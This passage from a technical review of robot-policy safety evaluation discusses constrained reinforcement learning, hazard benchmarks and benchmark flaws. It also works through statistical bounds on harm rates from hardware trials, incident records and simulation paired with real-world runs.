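Once software can count violations, developers can train a policy to produce fewer of them. The best-known example is SafeVLA, which despite its name comes from a different team than SafeVLA-Bench. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, model the safety requirements, provoke a wide range of unsafe behaviour, and then train the policy by constrained reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a policy learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The constrained version solves

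$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[C(\tau)\right] \le b$$

where $r$ is the reward for progress on the task and $b$ is a budget for the average cumulative cost. A common way to solve this is to multiply the excess cost by a weight and subtract it from the reward. The weight grows while the average cost is over budget and shrinks when it is under.

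The training takes place in Safety-CHORES, a simulated environment. *ShieldVLA* (2026), which reuses this environment, describes a wheeled robot with one arm in computer-generated homes. The homes contain five kinds of hazard: corners, blind spots, collections of fragile objects, critical points and dangerous equipment. The policy chooses among 20 commands, such as moving forward, extending the arm or picking something up. Because picking up is a single command, training in this environment cannot teach a policy how hard to squeeze.

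Zhang and colleagues report average improvements of 83.58 percent in safety and 3.85 percent in task performance over the best earlier method. Their safety measure is a cumulative cost that exists only in this environment. The percentage alone does not show whether the average cost fell from 10 to about 1.6 or from 100 to about 16, or whether violations became rarer or merely shorter.

*VLSA* (2025) criticises this approach for treating safety as a soft objective. After training, nothing in the policy enforces a limit, so safe behaviour depends on the network's probabilistic outputs. The formula supports this criticism because it limits only the average cost. A policy could meet a budget of 1 per rollout exactly with a cost of 0 in 99 rollouts out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other. The budget also applies only to the situations in the simulator. The training is a sensible way to make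 harm less frequent, but it is an empirical heuristic.

Later methods change how a policy learns which actions are unsafe. *SafeDojo* (2026) notes that ordinary constrained training needs many attempts and involves unsafe exploration. It instead trains the policy against a video model that predicts an action's outcome, and estimates the collision risk from that prediction. This avoids some dangerous attempts, but the policy learns to avoid the collisions that the video model predicts, and the model may miss some.

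Fan and colleagues used their safety rules in a simpler way, to select training examples. They ran π0.5 repeatedly from the same starting positions on one group of LIBERO tasks and collected 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each pairing a safe rollout with an unsafe one. Training the policy to prefer the safe rollout raised the share of rollouts without a violation from 85.0 to 90.8 percent, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. The best run reached 94.5 percent, so reporting it alone would have shown an improvement of 9.5 points instead of the average 5.8. Nearly all the unsafe successes in the training data involved an object that the robot had pushed more than 5 millimetres, so the policy had very little opportunity to learn to avoid other violations, such as hitting things hard.

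### Hazards that depend on meaning

Force and displacement limits miss dangers that depend on what an object is. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *HazardArena* that existing evaluations focus on whether a policy can execute an action and neglect whether the action makes sense in the scene. Their benchmark pairs each safe scene with an unsafe twin.

Suppose both scenes in a pair come with the instruction to pour a jug of water into a tray, but the tray holds seedlings in one and a live power strip in the other. An ordinary success rate would count pouring as a success in both scenes. The paired test counts it as a success with the seedlings and a failure with the power strip. Testing both scenes also helps separate caution from incompetence, because a policy that never manages to pour would seem careful if it were tested only with the power strip.

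The pairs still require a reliable way to judge safety. Peng and colleagues point out that HazardArena runs only in simulation and uses either tests for specific events or a vision-language model to determine what is unsafe. A model that misidentified the power strip as a seed tray would classify the pouring as safe.

### Scenes that solve themselves

Benchmarks can also contain plain mistakes. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) ran their own policies on a public benchmark task in which a robot has 15 seconds to pick up a box and place it inside a circle. In five of the task's 200 starting scenes, the software recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had meaningfully acted. The recording of one of these scenes shows the box starting directly above the circle while both arms stay still.

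The same five scenes, and no others, produced these instant successes in every evaluation the pair kept. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5 percent. That is a large error for policies this weak, though it would hardly matter for one that succeeds nine times in ten. One of the weak policies had a genuine success rate of 2.6 percent and would have scored 5 percent with the five scenes included. Several others never genuinely succeeded and would have scored 2.5 percent. The benchmark's original published evaluation did not include this task, so the mistake does not undermine its results.

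Kshirsagar and Rypkema measured task success and did not count violations, but a safe-success rate would have had the same flaw. An arm that stays still usually breaks no rule, so all five scenes would have counted as safe successes. A benchmark can also count violations that the policy did not cause. Fan and colleagues found 17 rollouts that broke a safety rule in the first recorded frame, and traced them all to two faulty starting states. They kept these rollouts in their results because the effect was at most half a percentage point for any policy on any group of tasks.

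Kshirsagar and Rypkema now exclude any success that took under a second and watch the recording of every success they claim. Including an idle policy among the baselines would be another easy safeguard.

### Why this kind of evidence dominates

Researchers give several reasons for relying on benchmarks. Some have good documentary support, but a few explain less than they appear to.

Proofs are hard to produce partly because contact is hard to model. Kim and colleagues list weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of physical contact among the field's persistent gaps. But a benchmark needs a contact model too, and Fan and colleagues warn that their simulated forces may be inaccurate. A proof has to state its contact model as an assumption, whereas a simulator returns a force in newtons even if its model is wrong. This difficulty therefore explains why proofs are scarce better than it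 justifies trusting benchmark scores.

Network size is also an obstacle, since today's large policies are far beyond what verifiers (programs that prove properties of a network) can usually handle. Li and colleagues list certified robustness over whole robot trajectories as an open problem. Some proofs about a robot with a large policy are still possible, because an engineer can prove properties of a safety filter without analysing the network whose commands it checks.

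Hardware trials can be slow, impractical or damaging to the robot. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, wanted to test policies on robots with worn gears, heavy loads and changing temperatures. They judged it impractical to assemble enough such robots and noted that extreme settings could damage the hardware, so they modelled these conditions in simulation and used two physical arms to check their method. Peng and colleagues ran more than 23,000 rollouts in simulation but only 360 on a physical arm to compare the simulation with reality. At an assumed two minutes per rollout, including resetting the scene, one arm would need about 770 hours to repeat the simulated set.

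Researchers simulate because hardware is slow, but that doesn't explain why so few of them state a bound on the failure probability, since they can run enough simulated rollouts to calculate one. Fan and colleagues do calculate 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how precisely they have measured each policy on their simulated tasks. These intervals cannot account for the difference between a simulated kitchen and a real one.

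"Safe" is also hard to define for open-ended tasks, as Fan and colleagues found when they wrote a new rule to catch a robot that pries or twists against furniture. The rule took about 35 lines of code and ran without trouble, but they could not justify its limit. They had taken the number from a data sheet about the arm's joints, and it did not carry over to twisting forces on the robot's body, so they kept the rule out of every headline score. A proof would have needed a justified limit too, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer benchmarks to proofs.

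The strongest reasons for using benchmarks are speed and comparability. Kshirsagar and Rypkema completed 200 simulated rollouts in 38 minutes for $3.49 of rented computing. Fan and colleagues applied the new twisting rule and all their existing ones to 600 stored rollouts in 1.3 seconds on a single processor core. They did not alter the original tasks, so anyone can compare the success rates with those on public leaderboards.

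Safety scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because each benchmark measures safety differently, so the same behavior could score well on one and badly on another. VLA-Arena treats safety as one of four dimensions across 11 groups of tasks and measures violations as a cumulative cost. LIBERO-Safety, which comes with 19,700 collision-free demonstrations for training, makes safety part of the success test, so its success rate is not equivalent to the original LIBERO's. OopsieVerse gives every object a health score from 0 to 100 and requires every score to stay above 95.

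Explanations based on incentives are more speculative. Plausibly, reviewers like large tables in which a new method comes first, and companies dislike bounds because a bound looks worse than the observed rate, as it did for the hypothetical mug arm. Fan and colleagues observe that standard leaderboards still rank policies mainly by task completion, and Li and colleagues write that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with what the models can do, but neither observation shows why researchers choose the evidence they do. Testing these explanations would require interviewing developers or comparing how papers with and without bounds fare in review.

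### What benchmarks do well

A proof can only address a property that somebody has written down. A benchmark also needs written rules, but testing many policies against a few general rules can reveal a problem nobody had in mind. For example, in one kitchen task tested by Fan and colleagues, the robot has to move an object from a drawer to a counter. Every successful rollout broke a safety rule, across nine different policies, so the cause probably lies in the task or the rule. It may be impossible to empty the drawer without hard contact, or the limit may be too strict for drawers.

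Benchmarks also help developers find weak designs before building them into a product. Peng and colleagues trained separate versions of π0.5 with and without the safety requirement added to the robot's instruction in plain English. On tasks where the robot must close a jar before lifting it, the requirement raised the share of engaged rollouts without a violation from 61.0 to 73.5 percent. On tasks with stacked tableware, it lowered the share from 69.7 to 61.5 percent. A developer who relied on the intuition that stating the requirement helps, or who tested only the jar tasks, would have adopted the change for all tasks.

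More training data did not always help either. Peng and colleagues trained π0.5 on between 8 and 40 demonstrations per drawer task, and safe success stayed near zero throughout. They suggest that the policy may need examples of near-failures and recoveries, which a dataset of only safe successes lacks. Finding this out on real robots would be expensive and dangerous, because it would mean repeatedly knocking objects over.

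### From a lower score to a deployed robot

Peng and colleagues also checked how well their simulated results matched results on a physical robot. They took their three strongest policies and recreated some of the clutter and drawer scenes with a real arm. They ran 30 rollouts in simulation and 30 on hardware for each of the twelve combinations of policy and condition.

The correlation between the simulated and physical rates was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. A correlation of 1 means that the two rates follow a straight line exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. In all four matched conditions, the three policies ranked in the same order by safe success in simulation as on hardware.

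The high figure for safe success therefore probably reflects success much more than safety. The comparison covered only twelve combinations, and human operators judged violations on hardware while software judged them in simulation, so it could have missed a real relation. Still, these results give developers no basis for using a simulated violation rate to predict the rate on hardware. The same kinds of accident did occur in both settings. For example, one policy opened the drawer only after knocking over an object, both in simulation and on hardware.

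Fan and colleagues ran a smaller hardware test with SmolVLA on a low-cost arm, which had to put four packaged items into a box. It succeeded in 26 of 40 rollouts, but four of those successes were unsafe because the item slipped or fell from the gripper too early and landed in the box anyway. One team member judged these events from video. The arm had no calibrated force sensor, so the test could not cover the force rules, which account for most of the violations in the simulated kitchens.

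Suppose a new version of the mug arm's policy breaks fewer rules than the old one in the same simulated scenes, by a margin too large to be luck. The developer then has good reason to believe that the new version is better by those rules in those scenes, and it is a reasonable candidate to try first on the real arm. But the scenes that Fan and colleagues scored contain no people or hot liquids, so a lower score in them gives no evidence about trapped fingers or scalds. To find out how often the arm presses too hard on someone's hand, the developer has to measure the force on the physical arm, with the cups, gripper pads and kinds of movement it will meet in use.

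## Repeated trials on real robots: bounding the failure rate

Suppose the developer of the mug arm runs 20 handovers on the physical arm, and the wrist sensor never reads above 30 newtons for three samples in a row. The observed rate of harmful events is zero, but the true rate may be higher. An arm that causes a harmful event in one handover out of ten would still complete 20 handovers without one about one time in eight. The developer can use the 20 results to calculate an upper bound on the true rate.

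### A record with no harmful events

Let $p$ be the probability that a handover includes the harmful event. If every handover has the same $p$ and none affects another, the chance that $n$ handovers in a row are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound $p_U$ is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

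The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true failure rate were higher than $p_U$, a set of trials with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Handovers, all harmless | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Testing time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 300 | 0.99% | 10 hours |
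| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

After 20 clean handovers, the developer still cannot rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that one handover in eight causes harm. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean handovers, and each further tenfold improvement takes about ten times as many. When comparing published figures, it also matters whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. For 20 clean trials, Gao and colleagues give a one-sided upper bound of 13.9 percent on the failure rate, but note that the lower end of a two-sided 95 percent interval for the success rate is 83.2 percent, which corresponds to a failure rate of 16.8 percent.

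At 60 handovers an hour, a bound of one harmful event per thousand handovers still allows 0.06 events an hour, or about one every 17 hours. If harmful events occur independently at a constant hourly rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound on $\lambda$ of about $3/T$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the mug arm causes less than one harmful event in a million hours, the developer would need about 3 million hours without one. This would take a single arm running day and night about 342 years, or a thousand arms about four months.

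The mug arm's protective stop also has a limit of one failure in a million hours, but engineers can calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. A learned policy has no parts with known failure rates, so the developer has to observe enough hours of operation or find another kind of argument.

### A record with some harmful events

If $k$ of the $n$ handovers are harmful, the upper bound is the rate at which seeing $k$ events or fewer would have a 5 percent chance:

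$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and with $k=0$ it reduces to the formula for trials with no failures. For 3 harmful handovers in 200, the bound is 3.8 percent, which supports the earlier claim of "at most 4 percent" for the mug arm.

Many textbooks teach a simpler margin of error based on the bell curve, but it is unsuitable for safety claims based on trials with no events. Its width is then zero, so 20 clean handovers would appear to prove that the arm never causes harm. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies in simulation, uses Clopper–Pearson because the stated confidence then holds at every sample size and every true failure rate.

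Each harmful event increases the number of handovers needed to support a given bound. To claim a rate of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the developer needs 299 handovers if none is harmful, 473 if one is, 628 if two are and 773 if three are. The developer has to choose one of these plans before testing. A developer who plans for 299 handovers, sees a harmful event at number 250 and then extends the test to 473 no longer has 95 percent confidence, because the developer had two chances to pass.

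Some robotics groups report a Bayesian result instead. They first treat every possible success rate as equally likely, then update with the observed successes and failures. For 20 clean handovers, this gives a 95 percent upper limit of 13.3 percent on the harm rate, close to the 13.9 percent above. The Bayesian result directly gives the probability that the harm rate is below the limit, but it depends on the starting assumption, which others may reject.

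### Tighter bounds and bounds on force

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) used less familiar statistical results to evaluate learned manipulation policies. They wanted guarantees that required few rollouts and no model of the robot, the policy or the environment.

The hardware test used a diffusion policy that had learned to empty ice from a red cup into a sink, on a table that held nothing else. The researchers then added other objects and ran 50 rollouts in each of two settings. The policy succeeded 38 times with no other red object in view and 4 times with one. The 95 percent lower bounds on the success rate were 0.641 and 0.035, respectively. A user who needs 60 percent success could therefore accept the policy in the setting with no other red object, although the bound still allows it to fail more than a third of the time.

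The method improves on Clopper–Pearson, which is slightly too cautious. Counts are whole numbers, so no bound calculated from the count alone can hold exactly 95 percent of the time for every possible success rate. Clopper–Pearson deals with this by usually holding more often than it has to. Vincent and colleagues instead draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and use it with the number of successes $s$ to find the lower bound $\underline{p}$:

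$$\Pr(S \le s-1 \mid \underline{p}) + U\,\Pr(S = s \mid \underline{p}) = 0.95$$

where $S$ is the number of successes in $n$ rollouts of a policy with success rate $\underline{p}$. Setting $U=0$ gives Clopper–Pearson. With a random $U$, the bound holds exactly 95 percent of the time, and no other bound at that confidence falls short of the true success rate by less on average. With 50 rollouts the average shortfall is at most 11.8 percentage points, whatever the true rate.

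The drawback is that two teams with identical results can publish different bounds, because the bound depends on a random draw. For 38 successes in 50 trials, it can fall anywhere from 0.640 to 0.662. The published bound of 0.641 is barely above the Clopper–Pearson value of 0.640, so the refinement made almost no difference here.

For a clean safety record the randomness is harder to accept. With no harmful events, the formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate of

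$$1-\left(\frac{0.05}{1-U}\right)^{1/n}$$

For 300 clean handovers and $U=0.5$, this bound is 0.76 percent, compared with 0.99 percent for Clopper–Pearson. But if $U$ is above 0.95, as it is in one draw out of twenty, the bound on the harm rate is exactly zero. This is statistically valid, since a 95 percent method may be wrong one time in twenty, but it is no reason to trust a robot near people. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for a published safety claim, even though its bound is slightly looser.

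Vincent and colleagues also give a bound for measured quantities, which could apply to the mug arm's peak force. The developer would record one number $f$ per handover, the highest force sustained for three consecutive samples. The bound is then

$$\Pr(f > x) \;\le\; \hat{q}(x) + \varepsilon \quad\text{for every force } x \text{ at once,}\qquad \varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{q}(x)$ is the share of test handovers with a peak above $x$. Their exact calculation makes $\varepsilon$ slightly smaller than this approximation. They checked the method on five simulated tasks, computing 100 bounds for each task from 40 rollouts apiece. The bounds on the whole distribution of reward held in 91 to 97 percent of cases, about what 95 percent confidence should produce in a check of that size.

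The bound covers every force at once, so a developer can't gain anything by choosing a favourable limit after seeing the recordings. A hospital could set a limit of 20 newtons and a pottery a limit of 50 for the same test, and the same 95 percent confidence would cover both results.

That flexibility makes the bound loose for rare events. With 300 handovers, $\varepsilon$ is about 7 percentage points. If 3 of the 300 exceed 30 newtons, the bound at that limit is 8 percent, while Clopper–Pearson gives 2.6 percent for the same data if the developer chose the limit beforehand. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 1 point takes about 15,000 handovers, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes 1.5 million.

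An older result is more useful for the largest forces. With 95 percent confidence, at most about $3/n$ of future handovers will exceed the highest force measured in $n$ test handovers. If the highest of 300 peaks was 41 newtons, the developer can claim at the same confidence level that at most 1 percent of later handovers will go above that. Neither result limits how far those handovers may exceed 41 newtons, so that limit would have to come from a proof or a mechanical force limiter.

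### What breaks the guarantee

All these bounds assume that the rollouts are independent and come from the same distribution. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down, before testing, the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starting conditions. They note that the assumptions fail if testers keep running rollouts until enough have succeeded, or test while the light changes at sunset.

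Stopping at a favourable moment can make test results very misleading. Suppose the mug arm is harmful in 13.9 percent of handovers. It will pass a 20-handover test cleanly one time in twenty, as the bound allows. If the developer starts again after each failed test and reports only the first clean one, there is a 40 percent chance of getting a clean test within ten attempts. The developer may not be acting dishonestly, since it is easy to blame a failed test on a loose cable and start again.

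Other statistical methods allow a developer to check the results after every rollout. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) uses one to compare policies, and the same principle works for a single policy. To test whether the harm rate is below 1 percent, the developer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.005 after each harmless handover and by 0.505 after each harmful one. If the true harm rate is 1 percent or more, the score cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 percent, however long the test runs. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and claim a rate below 1 percent. This takes 601 handovers if all are harmless, about twice as many as the fixed plan, but a harmful handover adds about 137 more instead of invalidating the plan.

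Rollouts can also affect one another. In the factory simulation in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), the robot works through a series of jobs without a reset, so each job starts from the state the previous one left. Treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, and the paper recommends using the whole run as the statistical unit or accounting for the dependence. On hardware, a person usually resets the scene between rollouts, but a worn pad, a badly calibrated sensor or a tired operator can still affect a whole session.

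For the mug arm, suppose the 300 handovers were run in 15 sessions of 20. If harm depends entirely on the session, for example because the force sensor is sometimes set up wrongly in the morning, the developer has 15 independent observations instead of 300. The upper bound on the share of bad sessions is then 18 percent. This is an extreme case, but the developer can't rule it out, because without any harmful events there is no way to see whether they cluster. Short sessions on many days are therefore better evidence than the same number of handovers in one week.

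Conditions in a laboratory can change without anyone noticing. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts and then, after an unrelated change to the lab, in 0 of 8 from identical starting positions. If the success rate had stayed at 65 percent, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. A common safeguard, used in *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), is to alternate between policies in random order so that changes in light, wear and the operator's attention affect them all about equally. This makes comparisons between policies fair, but an absolute failure rate can still be wrong because the bound for each policy describes whatever mixture of conditions occurred during the test.

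The choice of test scenes affects the measured failure rate. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from Toyota Research Institute, reports that absolute success rates are easy to shift by changing a task's difficulty. The researchers aimed for about 50 percent success because that separates policies best. This makes sense for comparing training methods, but a safety claim depends on the absolute rate. The mug arm's developer should therefore draw test cases at random from the stated operating domain, weighted by how often each occurs in use.

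Even random selection only covers the conditions included in the stated domain. Suppose one real handover in fifty involves a full mug, but the testers used only empty ones. After 300 clean tests, the developer can bound the harm rate for empty mugs at 1 percent, but if every full mug caused harm, the overall rate could be as high as 3 percent. After 2,995 clean tests, it could still be as high as 2.1 percent. Almost all of that remaining uncertainty comes from the untested full mugs, so more tests with empty ones cannot reduce it.

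Developers can't reliably guess which untested conditions matter. In simulated tasks, Vincent and colleagues found that recolouring a cube hardly affected a policy that lifted it, but recolouring a can and the floor badly affected a policy that moved the can. The mug arm's developer may likewise test handovers with a dummy hand to avoid hurting anyone. A dummy doesn't flinch, reach early or let go, so the developer would need separate evidence that the results also hold for people.

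The guarantee doesn't carry over to an updated model, because the new version starts with no clean rollouts. The developer may have good reasons to think the new version is no worse, but the old rollouts don't show that. If the company updates its thousand arms every month, no version will run for the four months needed to show a failure rate below one in a million hours.

Finally, a person or a sensor has to recognise the harmful event. The Toyota team had a separate group re-examine about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 hardware rollouts, and the success verdicts differed in 2.31 percent. Scoring errors of that size hardly matter for a success rate near 50 percent, but they are more than twenty times as large as a harm rate of 0.1 percent. If the testers of the mug arm miss half of the harmful events, the true upper bound is about twice the calculated one. A calibrated force sensor detects harm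 better than a person watching video, if it can measure that kind of harm.

### How many trials researchers run

According to Snyder and colleagues, robot manipulation papers usually run 10 to 60 trials and often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. Two recent papers fall within this range. *HAF-VLA* (2026) tested each method ten times per task on a humanoid robot. One success in ten gave a 95 percent interval of 2 to 40 percent for the success rate, and the paper warns against treating its results as significant differences. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) used 30 rollouts per task. Its method seated a gear in 25 of the 30, which gave an interval of 66 to 93 percent.

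Toyota Research Institute ran 50 hardware rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition, about 1,800 in total. For each starting position, the team ran all the policies in random order, without telling the evaluator which one was running. The evaluator matched the scene to a reference picture laid over the live camera image. This protocol is among the most careful in the field, but 50 rollouts without harm would only bound the harm rate at 5.8 percent.

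*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) gives the most detailed count, from a survey of 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered robot hands. Of these, 89 reported an experiment on a real robot, and 19 of the 89 gave no trial count. Another 39 gave a count per task or condition, most often 10, with a median of 15. Abuelsamen did the survey alone and may have missed some counts. He recommends about 100 trials for each task and condition, enough to measure a success rate to within 10 percentage points.

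| Clean rollouts per task | Where the number comes from | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most common count in Abuelsamen's survey | 25.9% |
| 15 | Median count in the same survey | 18.1% |
| 50 | Toyota Research Institute | 5.8% |
| 60 | Top of the usual range given by Snyder and colleagues | 4.9% |
| 100 | Abuelsamen's recommendation | 3.0% |

These are the best bounds such tests could support if the researchers had checked for a harmful event and never seen one. Most of the tests recorded only whether the robot completed its task, which it can do unsafely.

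Papers sometimes pool tasks, which makes their samples look larger. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) treats each rollout as an independent trial after an operator has reset and randomised the scene, and combines the results of a benchmark's tasks in one estimate. This is reasonable for an average success rate, but a pooled harm rate could hide that a robot is harmless at nine tasks and dangerous at a tenth, such as pouring. Thirty rollouts without harm on each of ten tasks support a bound of about 1 percent on the average harm rate over an equal mix of those tasks, but only 9.5 percent for any single task.

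Reporting may be improving. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) urged researchers to report their test conditions, use several measures besides success rate, analyse the results statistically and describe how the robot failed. *Mulligan*, among others, follows recommendations of this kind. It scores its policies on 50 starting positions not used to collect data and reports intervals with its results. Abuelsamen found that about two-thirds of papers since 2025 state a trial count, up from three-fifths before, but the counts have not grown since 2024.

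Automation can make larger tests practical. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, a system in which one robot cell scores and resets its own trials. It attempts to open or close a drawer about 850 times a day, with three human interventions in 24 hours. At that pace, 2,995 rollouts take three and a half days. But a learned classifier labels each rollout as a success or failure, and a learned policy resets the drawer, so errors in either can bias the result. Tasks involving a person's hand and a mug of tea are also much harder to reset than a drawer.

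### Hours in service and incident records

Deployed robots can accumulate far more hours than laboratory robots, and they meet conditions that testers did not anticipate. Gao and colleagues collect a few published examples. The company behind the π models reported that one of its policies made espresso for 13 hours without a break and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. STRANDS, a mobile robot project, reported a total of 104 days of autonomous operation across four deployments.

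Even on generous assumptions, these records support only weak bounds. If nothing harmful happened in the 13 hours of making espresso, the upper bound is 0.23 harmful events an hour, or about one every four hours. If the STRANDS robots ran around the clock for all 104 days without a harmful event, the upper bound is one in about 830 hours, which is still about 1,200 times the rate of one in a million hours. A long run that a company publishes because it went well is also biased in the same way as a test stopped at a favourable moment.

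The harm rate depends on which hours are counted. Gao and colleagues ask for explicit denominators, such as interventions per operating hour, so that readers can see downtime and human help. If the mug arm is switched on all day but hands over mugs for only two hours, counting all 24 hours makes its harm rate look twelve times lower. A fleet total can also hide differences between settings, because a million hours of moving boxes in a warehouse without incident are little evidence about the harm rate in a care home.

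Human intervention makes a record harder to interpret. If an attendant pulls the mug arm back whenever it moves oddly, a record with no injuries reflects the attendant as well as the arm. To make a claim about the arm alone, the developer would have to judge what would have happened each time without help. A cautious alternative is to count every intervention as a harmful event. AutoEval's drawer test had three interventions in 24 hours, which would give an upper bound of 0.32 harmful events an hour. That is probably far too pessimistic, since many interventions have nothing to do with danger, but a count of zero is correct only if none of the interventions prevented harm.

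Incident records add the problem of underreporting. An injury that needs a doctor will probably be recorded, while a hard squeeze of the fingers may not be. If people report a fraction $r$ of harmful events, and a fleet runs for $T$ hours without a report, the upper bound on the true rate is about

$$\lambda_U \approx \frac{3}{rT}$$

If only one harmful event in ten is reported ($r = 0.1$), 3 million hours without a report support a claim of at most one harmful event per 100,000 hours, not one per million. The operator has to estimate $r$ from another source, such as force logs or interviews with people who work beside the robot, because incident records contain only reported events.

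Underreporting matters less when incident records contradict a claimed failure rate, because any unreported events would only make the claim less believable. Suppose a seller claims at most one harmful event in a million hours, and a fleet of the same version reports three in its first 100,000 hours. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more events would be about 1 in 6,500. A few reports can therefore refute a claim of a low failure rate, but supporting such a claim takes millions of well-documented hours and a good estimate of how many events went unreported.

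## Simulated trials: rare failures and the gap to reality

Nobody can run one arm for millions of hours, but a simulator can run thousands of copies of it at once. Suppose the mug arm's developer simulates 300,000 handovers and none is harmful. The calculation for clean records then gives a 95 percent upper bound of one harmful event in 100,000 handovers. The bound is correct, but only for the simulated arm. The rate on hardware is

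$$p_{\text{real}} = p_{\text{sim}} + (p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{sim}})$$

and more simulation reduces the uncertainty about $p_{\text{sim}}$ alone. If the simulated hand is softer than a real one, the difference in brackets could be one in a hundred, and 300 million simulated handovers would not reveal it.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, trace the differences between simulation and reality to unrealistic lighting and textures in the images and inaccurate contact and friction in the physics. They note that current policies can be sensitive to both.

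Results may not even carry over from one simulator to another. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, trained a VLA from NVIDIA on a group of LIBERO tasks, and it succeeded in 97.65 percent of rollouts on them. With the same weights, it failed in all 68 industrial scenes in a different simulator, so a tight bound on failures in the first simulator would not have held in the second. Kim, who works for the company behind the ROBOGATE test suite, blames the change of simulator. But the objects, table layouts and cameras changed too, and the comparison can't separate their effects. A scripted controller completed all 68 scenes, which shows the tasks were feasible, though the images or the scaling of commands may still have been wrong for the learned policy.

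One way to deal with the gap is to assume a limit on it. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, take the distribution of states that a policy produces in simulation and calculate the worst average performance under any distribution within a chosen distance $k$ of it. They use the result to predict which of several walking policies will do best on a humanoid robot. For the rate of a single harmful event, their constraint works out to

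$$p_{\text{worst}} = p_{\text{sim}} + \sqrt{k\,p_{\text{sim}}(1-p_{\text{sim}})}$$

If the simulated harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and $k$ is only 0.01, the worst case is 11 in 10,000. A mismatch too small to affect ordinary behaviour can therefore multiply the rate of a rare event. The result depends on $k$, which Khor and Weng assume rather than measure.

### Measuring the gap with paired runs

Badithela and colleagues measure the gap. Their method, SureSim, applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Astronomers, for example, can classify a small set of galaxy images by eye and let software classify a much larger set. The images classified both ways show how far off the software is on average. In SureSim, hardware rollouts are the trusted measurements and simulated rollouts are the predictions. The procedure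 has four steps:

1. Draw test cases at random from the operating domain. For the mug arm, a case would specify the mug, its position and the position of the person's hand.
2. Build a simulated twin of every case.
3. Run the policy in every twin.
4. Choose $n$ of the cases at random and run the policy on hardware in those cases as well.

Let $Y_i$ be the hardware score in case $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated score, both between 0 and 1. With $N$ further cases that the testers run only in simulation, the simplest estimate of the average hardware score is

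$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

If the simulator is too optimistic by 10 points on average, the correction subtracts 10 points on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the simulator is poor, though it will be less precise.

The testers calculate one confidence interval for the simulated average and another for the correction, then add the two lower ends and the two upper ends to get the overall interval. The chances of error also add up, so for 90 percent confidence overall, Badithela and colleagues allow a 9 percent chance of error in the correction and 1 percent in the simulated average. The correction gets the larger share because it relies on a small number of hardware rollouts, while extra simulated rollouts are easy to run.

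In an invented example, the mug arm's developer runs 100 paired handovers and another 10,000 in simulation, and 76 percent of those 10,000 succeed. The table shows possible results for the pairs with two simulators.

| Outcome of the 100 pairs | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 70 | 53 |
| Success only in simulation | 5 | 22 |
| Success only on hardware | 1 | 18 |
| Failure in both | 24 | 7 |
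| Correlation between the two outcomes | 0.85 | About 0 |

With either simulator, 75 of the 100 simulated runs and 71 of the hardware runs succeed. The correction is −4 points and the estimate is 72 percent. The intervals differ greatly, though. (They use the bell-curve approximation to keep the arithmetic short; SureSim uses a method that is valid at any sample size.)

With simulator A, the simulated average is 76 ± 1.1 percent and the correction is −4 ± 4.1 points, so the sum is 72 ± 5.2 percent. The 100 hardware runs alone would give 71 ± 7.5 percent, and matching the narrower interval without simulation would take about 200 hardware runs. With simulator B, the correction is −4 ± 10.7 points and the sum is 72 ± 11.8 percent, so the developer would get a more precise estimate from the hardware runs alone.

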